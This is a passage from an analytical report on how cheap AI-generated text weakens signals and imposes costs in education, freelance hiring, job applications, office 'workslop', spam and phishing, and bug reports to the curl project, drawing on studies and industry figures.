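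Teachers can instead let students use AI and then ask them to explain their work. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026) reports on an introductory programming course that did this. Its students scored about 2% higher on the first exam than those in two earlier years, and between 0.15% lower and 1.76% higher on the second. None of these differences was statistically significant. Allowing AI therefore doesn't seem to have done much harm, but the course also changed its teaching, so the interviews may not be the reason. Interviewing 200 students for ten minutes each also takes about 33 hours.

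Rismanchian and colleagues suggest setting more problems that AI can't easily do, which is cheaper than supervising everyone. They warn that the set of such problems keeps changing, because newer models can read images and operate a web browser. A student on an online course could have an AI agent log in, answer the quizzes and submit every assignment. Unless the course includes a supervised test, passing it may soon prove very little. The same progress will make the ALEKS comparison less useful, because once AI can do graph problems just as easily, the gap between the two kinds of problem could close even as copying increases.

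Supervised exams are also vulnerable to smart glasses, which can photograph a question and display an answer to the wearer. Invigilators can inspect glasses, as they do phones, but this takes time and many students need glasses to read the paper.

### School bans

New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest US school districts, announced bans on student use of generative AI in September 2026. New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's is a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (September 2026).

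The ALEKS results suggest that New York's ban covers the ages at which there was least cheating to prevent. Study time on word problems hardly changed in Grade 5 and fell by 9% in middle school, compared with 31% in high school, where the ban doesn't apply. In the Chinese results, however, exam scores fell more among younger secondary students than among older ones. Younger children may also be harmed more if they never learn the basics.

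Chatbot bans are hard to enforce at any age. A school can block chatbots on its own computers, but students do homework at home, often with a phone beside them. A ban could therefore have little effect on copying at home while stopping most AI use in the classroom, where a teacher can see whether a student is asking for an explanation or an answer.

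## Job applications on Freelancer.com and the loss of a hiring signal

Employers judge applicants by what they write as well as by their grades. On Freelancer.com, a website where people hire programmers and other freelancers for short online jobs, almost every applicant is a stranger to the employer. Each applicant sends a short written proposal and a bid, the price she asks. Two teams of economists used the platform's records to study what happened once AI could write the proposal.

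### What a tailored proposal used to show

Galdin and Silbert studied about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024. An AI model scored the proposals for these jobs from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely each one engaged with the job. A proposal pasted almost unchanged from an earlier application got no points for tailoring.

Before ChatGPT, improving a proposal by one standard deviation helped an applicant as much as cutting her bid by $26, when the average bid was $149. Employers had good reason to value strong proposals, because workers who spent longer on an application wrote higher-scoring ones and were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. The average application took only about 90 seconds, so a chatbot could easily match it.

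In 2023 the platform introduced its own AI writing tool. Proposals written with it averaged 11.9 points, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT. By mid-2024 the score no longer predicted a five-star rating. Employers still gave proposals some weight, but they now valued a one standard deviation improvement only as much as a $15 lower bid. The time a worker spent on an application still predicted good work almost as well as before, but employers could no longer see that difference between workers in the text.

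Applicants together also seem to have spent more time on each job after ChatGPT, even though each application took less. The average time per application fell from 88 seconds to 65, but the number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63. On these averages, the total time spent applying for each job rose from about 43 minutes to 68. These totals are rough because Galdin and Silbert couldn't time every application.

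### A simulated market without the signal

Much else changed between 2021 and 2024, including how well programmers could do the jobs with AI's help. To isolate the effect of the lost signal, Galdin and Silbert modeled the pre-ChatGPT market and then made the proposals in the model uninformative.

Each worker in the model has an ability and a cost, which is the lowest payment she would accept for the job. She chooses a bid and an amount of effort that maximise her expected gain:

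*Expected gain = chance of getting the job × (bid − cost) − cost of effort*

More able workers find it easier to put effort into their proposals, so they put in more and get higher scores on average, though chance also affects the score. The employer looks at some of the applications and estimates each applicant's ability from her proposal and profile. He then hires the applicant who offers the best combination of ability and price, or hires nobody.

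The platform's records don't include workers' costs or abilities, so Galdin and Silbert inferred them from people's choices. If adding a dollar to a bid cuts a worker's chance of getting the job by 1% of its current level, her best bid is $100 above her cost, because the dollar she would gain by bidding higher equals the 1% of $100 she would lose. If she bids $150, her cost must be about $50. Similarly, if two workers would gain equally from a better proposal and one spends longer on it, Galdin and Silbert infer that she finds the effort easier and is therefore abler. From employers' choices, they estimate that employers will pay about $52 more for a worker whose ability is one standard deviation higher.

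Inferring ability from the effort put into a proposal is probably the weakest step. The five-star ratings support the inference, but an excellent programmer may simply dislike writing proposals.

In the simulated market without the signal, proposals cost nothing to write and tell employers nothing. Employers still see bids and profiles, but what a profile shows, such as reputation and country, explains only about 3% of the variation in ability. They hire workers from the ablest fifth 19% less often and workers from the least able fifth 14% more often. The changes are largest among workers with high costs:

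| Change in how often employers hire them | Lowest-cost fifth | Highest-cost fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Ablest fifth | −14.9% | −24.1% |
| Least able fifth | +13.8% | +38.6% |

More able workers tend to have somewhat higher costs, so they win fewer jobs when employers choose more by price. Average pay falls by 5% and workers' surplus by 4%. Employers' surplus rises by less than 1%, because the savings on pay slightly outweigh the loss from hiring less able people. Workers bear the loss here because they compete on price, whereas the employer bore it in the opening cover-letter example because pay was fixed.

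Total surplus falls by only 1%. A large change in who gets hired can cause a small loss because society loses only the difference between the surplus from the original worker and the surplus from the replacement. Suppose an employer replaces a worker whose work is worth $100 to him and costs her $60 to do with one whose work is worth $80 and costs $42. The surplus falls by $2, from $40 to $38, but the first worker loses everything she would have earned above her cost.

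The sums are also small. Payments on the whole platform were a little over $130 million in 2024, so 1% is about $1.3 million. Surplus isn't the same as payments, so this figure is only a rough guide to the scale.

The 1% figure excludes the time employers spend on extra applications, because the simulation holds the number of applications constant. It also excludes any loss from able workers who might leave the platform. By design, it excludes any benefit from AI improving the work itself.

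### What happened when the platform introduced its AI tool

Freelancer.com launched its AI Bid Writer without warning on 19 April 2023. With one click, it wrote a proposal tailored to the job. Only workers on membership plans costing at least $8.95 a month could use it, and employers couldn't see who had. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) studied 5.8 million applications for web-programming and internet-marketing jobs between January and September 2023. They measured tailoring by how many distinctive words a proposal shared with the job advertisement.

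In a difference-in-differences comparison of workers with and without access to the tool, access raised the tailoring of proposals by 0.16 standard deviations on average, and using the tool raised it by 1.31. Workers who had previously written the least tailored proposals improved most, which narrowed the gap in tailoring that employers had relied on as a hiring signal.

Employers often message a few applicants before choosing one, and Cui and colleagues count such a message as a callback. After the launch, the link between a tailored proposal and a callback weakened by 51.8%. This figure comes from comparing the whole market before and after the launch, with no comparison group, and GPT-4, released five weeks earlier, may explain part of the drop. But the link weakened in the first month after the launch, and it weakened more among employers who had recently hired on the platform (51%) than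 among the rest (28.5%). Both findings suggest that employers noticed the change.

Workers who didn't use the tool were affected too. The link weakened by 70% for proposals written with the tool and by 36% for the others. Some of the others may have been written with ChatGPT, but workers who still tailored their own proposals probably got less in return because other people were using AI, which makes their loss an externality.

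Employers turned instead to workers' reputation scores, which the platform calculates from reviews and past jobs. The link between these scores and callbacks grew 22% stronger, though the link with job offers didn't change significantly. Galdin and Silbert found a similar shift over a longer period. Employers valued a one standard deviation better reputation as much as a $28 lower bid before ChatGPT, and as much as a $46 lower bid in 2024.

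Employers may still notice some of the effort workers put into AI-written proposals. Workers sent more than three quarters of these proposals within a minute of clicking the button. The same worker was more likely to get a job when she spent longer editing. Spending about three more minutes was associated with a 0.29 percentage point higher chance, compared with an average of 0.44%. The editing may not be the cause, since people probably take more care over jobs that suit them.

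### Why both studies can be right

Cui and colleagues found no visible change in total hiring, pay or job completion after the launch. This may seem to contradict the simulation, but the two sets of results are fairly close:

| | Simulation without the signal | Coding jobs, before and after ChatGPT | Two job categories, five months after the tool's launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of jobs that lead to a hire | −1.5% | −3% | No visible change |
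| Average winning bid | −5% | −5% | No visible change |
| Completion rate | Not simulated | −1% | No visible change |
| Applications per job | Held constant | +117% | No large increase |

The simulation predicts only small changes in the totals, even though it removes the signal completely. In the five months after the launch, about half of the signal's link with callbacks remained, so the expected changes were even smaller and would be hard to see on a chart. Employers could also pay more attention to work histories, whereas the simulation assumes that they value reputation as much as before.

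The large changes in the simulation are in which workers get the jobs, and Cui and colleagues had no measure of ability that could show whether this happened. Stable completion rates are mildly reassuring, but they would also be stable if employers were hiring weaker programmers who used AI to finish the work. The 5% fall in actual winning bids matches the simulation but isn't strong support for it, because the average of all bids fell by almost as much and many other things could have lowered bids.

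### Who loses when reputation counts for more

A freelancer with no reviews can't rely on her reputation to get hired. Galdin and Silbert estimate that before ChatGPT, employers would pay about $87 more for a worker with a high reputation than for one who had never been hired on the platform, if their proposals made them seem equally able. A newcomer could make up $51 of that with a proposal two standard deviations better than her rival's. By 2024 the same advantage was worth only $30, and employers gave reputation more weight.

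Newcomers as a group lose little in the simulation, where hiring changes much less between groups that employers can see than between levels of ability. Able newcomers do lose, because employers can't tell them from other newcomers. Real employers gave reputation more weight, so newcomers may have done worse than the simulation suggests. Cui and colleagues think this shift may favour established workers, but they did not measure how many newcomers lost work.

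A worker's first job is worth more than its pay because it brings a review. Galdin and Silbert estimate that more than a quarter of workers would have paid to be hired, probably for this reason. If able newcomers give up before getting a first review, employers lose them for every later job as well. The calculation behind the 1% figure treats each job separately, so it leaves out this loss.

Relying more on work history may still be sensible. In *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, Qian and Yu (2026) model an employer who sees applicants' qualifications and work history but has to infer everything else from material that applicants can manipulate. If equally qualified applicants differ enough in their skill at manipulation, the best rule for society is to ignore that material almost entirely. They also propose a compromise in which the employer accepts people with strong records directly and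 lets some of the others compete on what they write. This would keep a route open for newcomers, but it has only been worked out in theory.

### Applications for ordinary jobs

Freelancer.com limits how often people can apply, which may be why the new tool didn't cause a surge in applications. Free members could send six bids a month, and members on the $8.95 plan could send 100. Applicants for ordinary jobs usually face no such limit. The chief executive of Greenhouse, a recruitment software company, told Fortune (2026) that a tool costing about $20 will apply to every job on Greenhouse's platform. The average job there gets around 254 applicants.

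Employers who use Ashby, another recruitment platform, now process about 291 applications per hire, up from roughly 100 in early 2021 (Axios, 2026). The figures come from more than 100 million applications (*Recruiting Headlines' About that Surge in Job Applications*). Fortune (2025) reported that applications on LinkedIn rose by more than 45% in a year, partly because of AI tools, and reached 11,000 a minute in June 2025.

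AI probably caused only part of this increase. Ashby's comparison starts almost two years before ChatGPT's release, and people also send more applications when jobs are scarce. The direct burden on recruiters is also modest. If a recruiter spends 30 seconds on each application, 191 extra ones take about an hour and a half per hire. But applicants as a group gain little from tripling their applications for the same number of jobs, and choosing the wrong person for a permanent job costs far more than doing so for a $150 task.

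Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, tested how well people can judge whether a writer has experience in a field. In 2023 they recruited 343 people to write pitches, either for jobs in data science and management consulting or for new businesses in retail and education. Each person wrote about one field they had worked in and one they hadn't, first without ChatGPT and then with it. The researchers then asked 801 people with hiring or investing experience to estimate the chance that each writer had worked in the field. These evaluators were told which pitches involved ChatGPT.

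ChatGPT increased the errors of people judging the pitches by 4% to 9%, depending on the measure. Their average estimate of the share of experts was 45% with or without ChatGPT, but they found it harder to tell who the experts were. They also said they would pay about $2 more per pitch, on top of $37, for better evidence such as a background check.

However, the pitches revealed very little about expertise even without ChatGPT. Half of the writers were experts, so an evaluator who answered "50%" every time would have an average squared error of 0.25. The real evaluators averaged 0.30 without ChatGPT and 0.31 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance on this measure. When they put the chance of expertise above 80%, the writer was an expert 54% of the time. AI can't destroy much information in a signal this weak, and an employer who stopped reading cover letters might lose little.

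The effect also depends on whom AI helps most. Experts become harder to identify if AI mainly improves other people's pitches, and easier if it mainly improves their own. Among writers from non-English-speaking countries, ChatGPT helped experts more, possibly because they knew what to say but struggled to say it in English. The estimates imply that evaluators' errors fell by around 16% for this group.

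Employers can also replace the lost signal. *Better Together (2025)* reports on two experiments in which AI interviewed applicants for early-career technical jobs. Finalists chosen with the help of these interviews passed the final human interview about 20 percentage points more often than finalists chosen by résumé. AI may therefore improve selection in some jobs, but in the Axios report, 38% of American applicants said they had abandoned an application because it included an AI interview.

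### "Workslop" and trust between colleagues

Inside companies too, a clear ten-page report used to be decent evidence that a colleague had thought about the problem, because writing one took days. Researchers at BetterUp, a coaching company, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab coined the word "workslop" for AI-generated content that "masquerades as good work" but doesn't help with the task, as MacLellan (2025) reported in Fortune.

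BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions* reports on a survey of 1,150 full-time American desk workers in August and September 2025. Of these, 40% said they had received workslop in the past month, and each incident took about two hours to deal with. BetterUp puts the cost at $186 per employee a month, or $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people.

These two figures are consistent only if the $186 applies just to employees who received workslop. If it applied to all 10,000, the total would be $22 million a year. Counting only the 40% gives $8.9 million, or about $74 a month for each employee in the company.

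Even that overstates the harm from AI, because colleagues sent each other bad documents before ChatGPT. Alex Liebscher, a researcher at BetterUp, told AB magazine, an accountancy publication, that the two hours are only about 20 minutes more than if the sender hadn't used AI. On that basis, AI is responsible for a sixth of the cost, or about $12 per employee a month. Users in the Stanford valuation survey put AI's worth at $124.50 a month on average. Workslop would cancel more than half of a benefit that size if the full cost is counted, and about a tenth if only AI's share is. The lower figure seems closer to the truth for documents that someone would have written anyway. When AI leads people to produce reports that nobody would otherwise have written, the full two hours count.

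The survey has other weaknesses. Respondents had to guess whether a document came from AI and estimate the time from memory. BetterUp also has an interest in the result, since its summary of the findings ends by advertising its platform as the solution.

A separate study of office workers, *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace? (2026)*, suggests that the problem is real, though it doesn't quantify it. In the study, 187 respondents (18.9%) said AI shifted work to the recipient instead of removing it. One complained about colleagues who send AI-written documents and ask for an accuracy check: "it's as if they're subcontracting the work to ME!"

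Recipients in that study looked for signs that a person had paid attention to the document, and trusted the sender less when they found none. One said they would be on guard about anything else that person sent. Office workers have to keep dealing with the same people, so the risk of losing their trust gives them a reason to hold back that applicants on Freelancer.com don't have.

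## AI-written spam and phishing email

Phishing means posing as a trusted sender to get a password or a payment. Unlike colleagues, phishers and spammers never meet the people they write to. If text that takes little effort to produce does serious harm anywhere, email is a likely place.

The best-known evidence is that AI now writes about half of all spam, but this share is a poor measure of harm. Suppose a household received 100 spam emails a month in 2022, all written by people, and receives 100 a month now, half of them written by AI. The household is no worse off unless the AI-written emails do more damage. Calculating the net social benefit requires knowing how the amount of spam and the damage it does have changed.

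### How much spam AI writes

The figure comes from *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the email security company Barracuda. They analysed hundreds of thousands of unwanted and malicious emails that Barracuda caught between February 2022 and April 2025.

Spammers don't say whether they used AI, so the researchers needed another way to check their detector. They ran it on emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. People must have written almost all of these, so the researchers treated any that the detector attributed to AI as a false alarm. They also had AI write a varied set of emails and measured how many the detector missed.

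By April 2025, AI was writing at least 51% of the spam, and probably more, because a detector tuned to avoid false alarms misses some AI text. For instance, if the detector wrongly flagged 1% of human emails and caught 80% of AI ones, a flagged share of 51% would mean AI had written about 63%.

AI was much less common in business email compromise, a fraud in which a criminal poses as an executive or supplier and asks a company for a payment. AI wrote at least 14% of those emails.

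Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that the AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than the others, but were no more urgent. Some were reworded versions of the same message, which suggests that attackers were testing which wording got past filters and attracted clicks. The attackers' tricks had hardly changed, so some of the 51% may be old spam corrected by a chatbot.

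No newer study seems to have repeated the measurement. MIT Technology Review was still citing the April 2025 figure in an article that Barracuda (2026) summarises. Other security companies have published newer numbers, but these vary widely. According to SecureWorld's *'Cloudy with a Chance of Skynet' Defines 2025 Email Security*, AI wrote 1% to 4% of detected phishing attacks until late 2025, and then 56% of the attacks that got past filters that December. The jump may be partly an artefact of comparing detected attacks with missed ones. ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* reports that another company, Kaseya, cites a figure of 83%. Companies that sell protection against AI phishing also have a reason to prefer high numbers.

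### Whether there is more of it

The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry body, counts the fake websites that phishing messages link to. APWG (2026) recorded 1,069,681 of them in the second quarter of 2026, up 10% from the first. June's count was the highest for any month since April 2023, but the April 2023 count was 40% higher and came only five months after ChatGPT's release.

The group's count of phishing email campaigns fell from 81,710 in the third quarter of 2025 to 35,583 in the first quarter of 2026, then rose to 83,951 in the second. The cause is more likely a change in reporting, since some email systems stop users from forwarding phishing messages to the group. Criminals' use of AI can't plausibly have more than halved and then recovered in that time.

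The security company Cofense caught a phishing email every 19 seconds in 2025, compared with every 42 seconds in 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Drives Doubling of Phishing Attacks in a Year* attributes the increase to AI. But a company also catches more phishing if it gains customers or improves its filters.

Older figures suggest that spam had little room to grow as a share of email. When investigators shut down Rustock, a network of more than a million infected computers, in March 2011, spam worldwide fell by a third and all email fell by a quarter, so spam must have made up about three quarters of email at the time. Barracuda's analysis of 3.1 billion emails in January 2026 classed one in three as malicious or unwanted, according to Samaa TV. The two figures cover different sets of email, so they don't prove that spam has declined, but they aren't evidence that AI has caused a flood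 of it either.

### Why bulk spam gains little from cheaper writing

Long before ChatGPT, spam cost society far more than it earned. In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated that it cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. Other people lost about $100 for every dollar of revenue. The true ratio was probably worse, because the cost estimate covers only the United States while the revenue is worldwide, and because spammers and merchants kept only part of that revenue as profit.

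Nothing in the data on spam volume suggests that AI has doubled the cost of spam. If it had, the extra $20 billion (before inflation) would cancel about an eighth of the $172 billion that users say generative AI is worth to them, or most of the benefit if the sceptical estimate of its value, $25 billion, is right.

A spammer makes money if the response rate is above this level:

*Break-even response rate = cost per message / profit per response*

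Writing is a tiny part of the cost of bulk spam because the same text is used in millions of messages. Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012) describes an experiment in which researchers took over part of a spam network and tracked 345 million emails advertising medicines. Filters blocked about three quarters, and the rest led to 28 attempted purchases. If the advertisement cost $50 to write, the writing cost per email was about a hundred-thousandth of a cent. If AI wrote it for free, the share of emails that must lead to a sale for the spammer to break even would barely change.

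Making messages easier to write matters more when each one is different. Before AI, a criminal had to choose between sending everyone the same text and writing a careful letter to each target.

### An experiment with 7,700 university staff

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested whether AI removes that choice. As part of the security training at a German university, they assigned each of 7,741 employees to one of four kinds of email. Anyone who clicked the link saw a page explaining the exercise.

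| Type of email | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

(Czybik and colleagues give 10.0% for the third row because they divide by emails sent rather than delivered.)

Personalised AI emails cost less than $0.03 each. A researcher with expertise in phishing spent seven minutes on each of the hand-written ones.

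People clicked on personalised AI emails at almost three times the rate of generic ones, but part of that gap reflects who received them. Only people with information about themselves online could get a personalised email, while most of the generic emails went to people without any. The researchers also sent generic emails to about 600 people who did have information online. Between 5.6% and 7.6% of them clicked on the AI version, depending on how much information there was, and between 3.3% and 6.1% clicked on the human-written one. Among comparable people, personalising the email raised clicks by roughly half compared with a generic AI email, and roughly doubled them compared with a generic human-written one.

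The employees knew that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered all the rates. But the university had told its spam filter to let the emails through, while a real criminal would have to get past it. After clicking, a victim also still has to type in a password or send money before losing anything.

Smaller studies found much higher rates. *Artificial Intelligence Achieves 54% Success Rate in Email Scams* (Frank on Fraud, 2025) describes one with 101 participants. In that study, 54% clicked on AI-written emails and 54% on emails by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. The German experiment used small models that can run on a criminal's own computer, so a stronger model might have come closer to the human writer there too.

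### What a three-cent email changes

Suppose a scammer gets $500 from each victim and pays a writer $15 an hour. An email that takes seven minutes to write costs $1.75, so a hand-written campaign breaks even if 0.35% of recipients pay, or one in 286. If AI writes the emails for $0.03 each, the campaign breaks even at 0.006%, or one in about 16,700.

The next table is based on the click rates from the experiment and the assumption that 1% of people who click lose $500 each. The rate used for generic AI emails is 6.8%, the average among people with information online.

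| Type of email | Cost | Expected takings | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by a person | $1.75 | $1.21 | −$0.54 |
| Personalised by AI | $0.03 | $0.52 | $0.49 |
| Generic, written by AI | almost nothing | $0.34 | $0.34 |

Scammers lose money on personalised emails to ordinary people when a person writes them, but make money when AI does. Even then, each one makes only 15 cents more profit than the generic email they would otherwise send. A filter that stopped 99% of both kinds would remove this advantage, because a personalised email would bring in about half a cent but cost three cents to make, while a generic one would still make a small profit.

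For a target worth $50,000, such as a company's finance director, a hand-written email was already very profitable, with expected takings of $121. Cheap writing matters less for such targets, which may be one reason AI had written only 14% of business email fraud when it was writing half of all spam. This suggests that the people most at risk from AI phishing are those with a few hundred or a few thousand dollars to lose, who used to have too little money to justify a personally written email.

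### Reported fraud losses

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) compiles complaints from the public to its Internet Crime Complaint Center. Reported losses reached $20.9 billion in 2025, 26% more than the year before. For the first time, the FBI also counted complaints that mentioned AI and found 22,364, with losses of $893 million.

| Type of crime | All reported losses | AI-related losses | AI-related share |
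|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and similar scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Phishing and spoofing | $216 million | $10 million | 4.8% |
| All internet crime | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

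The AI-related figures depend on victims noticing AI, and they usually can't. If AI wrote 14% of business email fraud and those emails were as lucrative as the rest, they brought in about $427 million, roughly fourteen times the losses victims attributed to AI. The FBI says its figures may be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

The $893 million may be too high in another sense, because a scam can involve AI without AI causing the loss. A company that fell for a polished AI-written email might also have fallen for a clumsier one written by a person. Some complaints may mention AI only because the scammer claimed to be selling an AI product, such as a trading program that never loses money.

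Little of the $893 million clearly involves email. More than two thirds comes from investment fraud, where AI's role includes fake videos of celebrities and the first contact is often through a text message, an advertisement or a dating app. Business email compromise and phishing, the two categories closest to email, total only $40 million.

Fraud losses grew more slowly in percentage terms after ChatGPT appeared. They rose by about 57% a year from 2020 to 2022, from $4.2 billion to $10.3 billion, and by about 27% a year from 2022 to 2025. In dollars, the yearly increase was slightly larger in the later period, at $3.5 billion compared with $3.1 billion. The earlier period also included the pandemic and a boom in cryptocurrency, so growth might have slowed even more without AI. The trend is therefore only weak evidence against AI having a large effect on fraud.

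Older people don't seem to bear a much larger share of the losses from AI-related fraud than from other fraud. People aged 60 and over reported 39% of the AI-related losses and 37% of all losses.

### Two scams that used ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes two scams that very likely ran from Cambodia, as well as several political campaigns.

In the first, which OpenAI calls "Date Bait", scammers advertised a fake dating service to Indonesian men on social media. The ads led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. Human workers then took over on the messaging app Telegram, using ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed the men to pay for a series of "missions". In one letter, the scammers demanded 20.5 million rupiah (about $1,200) to correct a data error they had invented. They also used ChatGPT for ordinary office work,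 such as reports on how much they expected to take from each victim.

OpenAI thinks the network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. Its main evidence is what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, which suggests they were taking in thousands of dollars a day. Nobody has verified these figures. An income of $5,000 a day would come to about $1.8 million a year.

The second scam, "False Witness", targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. The scammers posed as lawyers who could recover the money for a fee, and used ChatGPT to make fake bar association membership cards. They most often asked it for translations, including replies in American English or in the style of a lawyer. Individual victims may have lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI couldn't confirm this either.

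Both scams are old, and OpenAI argues that AI-written content probably did not determine how well the operations in its report worked. In "Date Bait" it gives more weight to the targeted advertisements. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion fits what Hao and colleagues found in email. Translation may be the exception. A gang that can write fluent Indonesian or legal English without hiring fluent staff can reach victims it previously could not, which would increase harm.

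### Whether AI filters cancel the advantage

The same models that write phishing emails can also detect them. *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024) tested how well four models, now several generations old, could identify the intent of phishing emails. They recognised malicious intent well, even when it wasn't obvious. They sometimes did better than people, but were often slightly less accurate.

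Besides wording, a filter can check who sent a message, where the links lead and whether thousands of similar messages arrived at once. These checks may explain why Asaf Cidon, one of Hao's co-authors, thinks AI spam isn't something to worry about as long as it remains plain text (Shein, 2025, *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*).

The German experiment is less encouraging, because the university's commercial security software flagged only one of the researchers' 3,949 emails. They note that the software could have caught more by looking for the sender names they reused, but a filter can learn such a pattern only after a campaign has begun.

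Spammers have long adapted to filters. When filters began blocking certain words, spammers misspelled them. When email providers let users mark messages as "not spam", spammers used accounts they controlled to vote for their own messages. In four months of Yahoo data from 2009, 63% of "not spam" votes came from accounts that had never reported any spam. Spammers' latest tactic is to have AI reword each message, and email providers usually respond to new tactics with better filters.

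Email filters already used machine learning before ChatGPT, so only the improvement since then counts as a benefit of generative AI. No published figure shows how large that improvement is, what it cost, or whether it has kept up with attackers.

### How large the unattributed harm could be

Many victims never report a fraud. TechSpot's *Online fraud is a $150 billion nightmare for Americans* (2026) puts the total at about seven times the FBI's figure, and Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) mentions estimates of more than $500 billion a year. The share that AI caused is just as uncertain, so the table combines the three totals with two assumptions. One is that AI caused the 4.3% of losses that victims linked to it. The other is that AI caused all growth in losses since 2022, about 51% of the 2025 total.

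| Total losses in a year | If AI caused 4.3% | If AI caused all growth since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| $20.9 billion (reported to the FBI) | $0.9 billion | $10.6 billion |
| $150 billion | $6.4 billion | $76 billion |
| $500 billion | $21 billion | $253 billion |

The last column is an extreme case, since losses were growing faster before ChatGPT. Only its highest figure, which also relies on the largest estimate of fraud, exceeds the $172 billion that users say AI is worth. The sceptical estimate of AI's worth is $25 billion, and a moderate assumption would cancel that out. For example, if AI caused a fifth of $150 billion in fraud losses, the harm would be $30 billion.

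These sums cover every kind of fraud, including phone calls and fake videos, so email accounts for only part of them. They also count all stolen money as a loss. That is reasonable for an American total when the thieves are abroad, as many are, but a worldwide total would be much lower if it counted the thieves' gains. None of the figures includes the victims' distress or the suffering of the trafficked workers whom gangs in Southeast Asia force to run many of these scams.

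Comparing countries might provide better evidence. Before generative AI, scammers could already write passable English, but few could write good Finnish or Hungarian. If AI helps scammers mainly by writing fluent text, fraud losses should have grown fastest since 2022 in countries whose languages few scammers knew.

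## Machine-written reports and papers sent to reviewers

A filter can throw away most spam before anyone reads it. Reports of software security flaws and papers sent to scientific journals are harder to filter, because a few matter a great deal and only an expert can tell which. AI can now write either in minutes, but checking one still takes an hour or more.

### What it costs to find a valid report

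Suppose a software project receives 100 reports of security flaws, an expert needs an hour to check each one, and five are valid. The project spends 100 hours to learn about five flaws, or 20 hours per flaw. In general:

*Checking time per valid report = time per report / share of reports that are valid*

| Valid reports out of 100 | Hours of checking per valid report |
|---|---|
| 50 | 2 |
| 15 | 6.7 |
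| 5 | 20 |
| 1 | 100 |

If each report takes an expert an hour to read, and learning about a real flaw is worth 40 hours of the expert's time, reading the reports is worthwhile as long as at least 2.5% are valid. Below that, the project would do better to ignore all of them, including the valid ones. People who send false reports therefore harm honest reporters as well as reviewers.

### False reports to curl

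The best-documented case is curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, with about 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has published figures on its security reports for years. In April 2019 curl started a bug bounty, which pays people who report real flaws. Stenberg wrote that by January 2024 it had received 415 reports, of which 64 (15%) were real security flaws and 77 were mostly ordinary bugs.

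Bad reports had usually been easy to dismiss, but one that arrived in December 2023 was written in good English and proposed a fix for a serious memory error. Stenberg read the code three times before asking the sender any questions, and didn't establish until the afternoon that the error didn't exist. He concluded that better-written bad reports are worse because they take longer to rule out.

Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (July 2025) reported that about 20% of the security reports submitted to curl that year were "AI slop" and only about 5% had identified a real flaw. Each report occupied three or four members of the security team for 30 minutes to three hours each. If 3.5 people spend an hour each on a report, the team spends 70 hours checking reports for each real flaw it finds when 5% are valid, compared with 23 hours at the earlier rate of 15%. Some members had only about three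 hours a week for curl.

The bounty made false reports worth sending. It paid out over $100,000 for 87 flaws, or about $1,150 each. Someone whose report has a 0.5% chance of being valid can therefore expect to earn about $6 on average. That is too little to justify spending a day on the report, but enough if a chatbot can write it in five minutes.

Money can't be the whole explanation, though. HackerOne, the website that handled curl's reports, found no meaningful increase over the same year at other open-source projects with bounties, such as Ruby and Rails. Stenberg doesn't know why curl was affected more. Curl's experience in 2025 is therefore a poor guide to how much time the average project loses to false reports.

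The curl bounty ended on 31 January 2026. Far fewer reports arrived in February, but curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop came from ending the bounty.

### Real flaws found with AI

While some people sent curl false reports, others used AI to find real flaws in it. According to Stenberg's *A new breed of analyzers* (2025), the first accurate report that seemed to rely on AI came from Google's Big Sleep team in August 2025. The next month, security researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl a list of more than 200 possible problems, found mostly with the AI tool ZeroPath. The list led to about 50 fixes. One problem reported that autumn was a memory leak that had been in the code for over a decade, even though curl's developers constantly check the code with conventional tools.

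By mid-October curl's developers had worked through 809 possible problems from ZeroPath and a rival, Aisle, and had confirmed and fixed about 15%, or roughly 120, according to Stenberg's weekly email, *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*. This rate isn't directly comparable with the bounty's 5%, because it includes ordinary bugs. By May 2026 AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 fixes, including fixes for probably a dozen or more published security flaws, as Stenberg reported in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). AI also reviews proposed changes to curl alongside human reviewers and catches some mistakes before they reach users.

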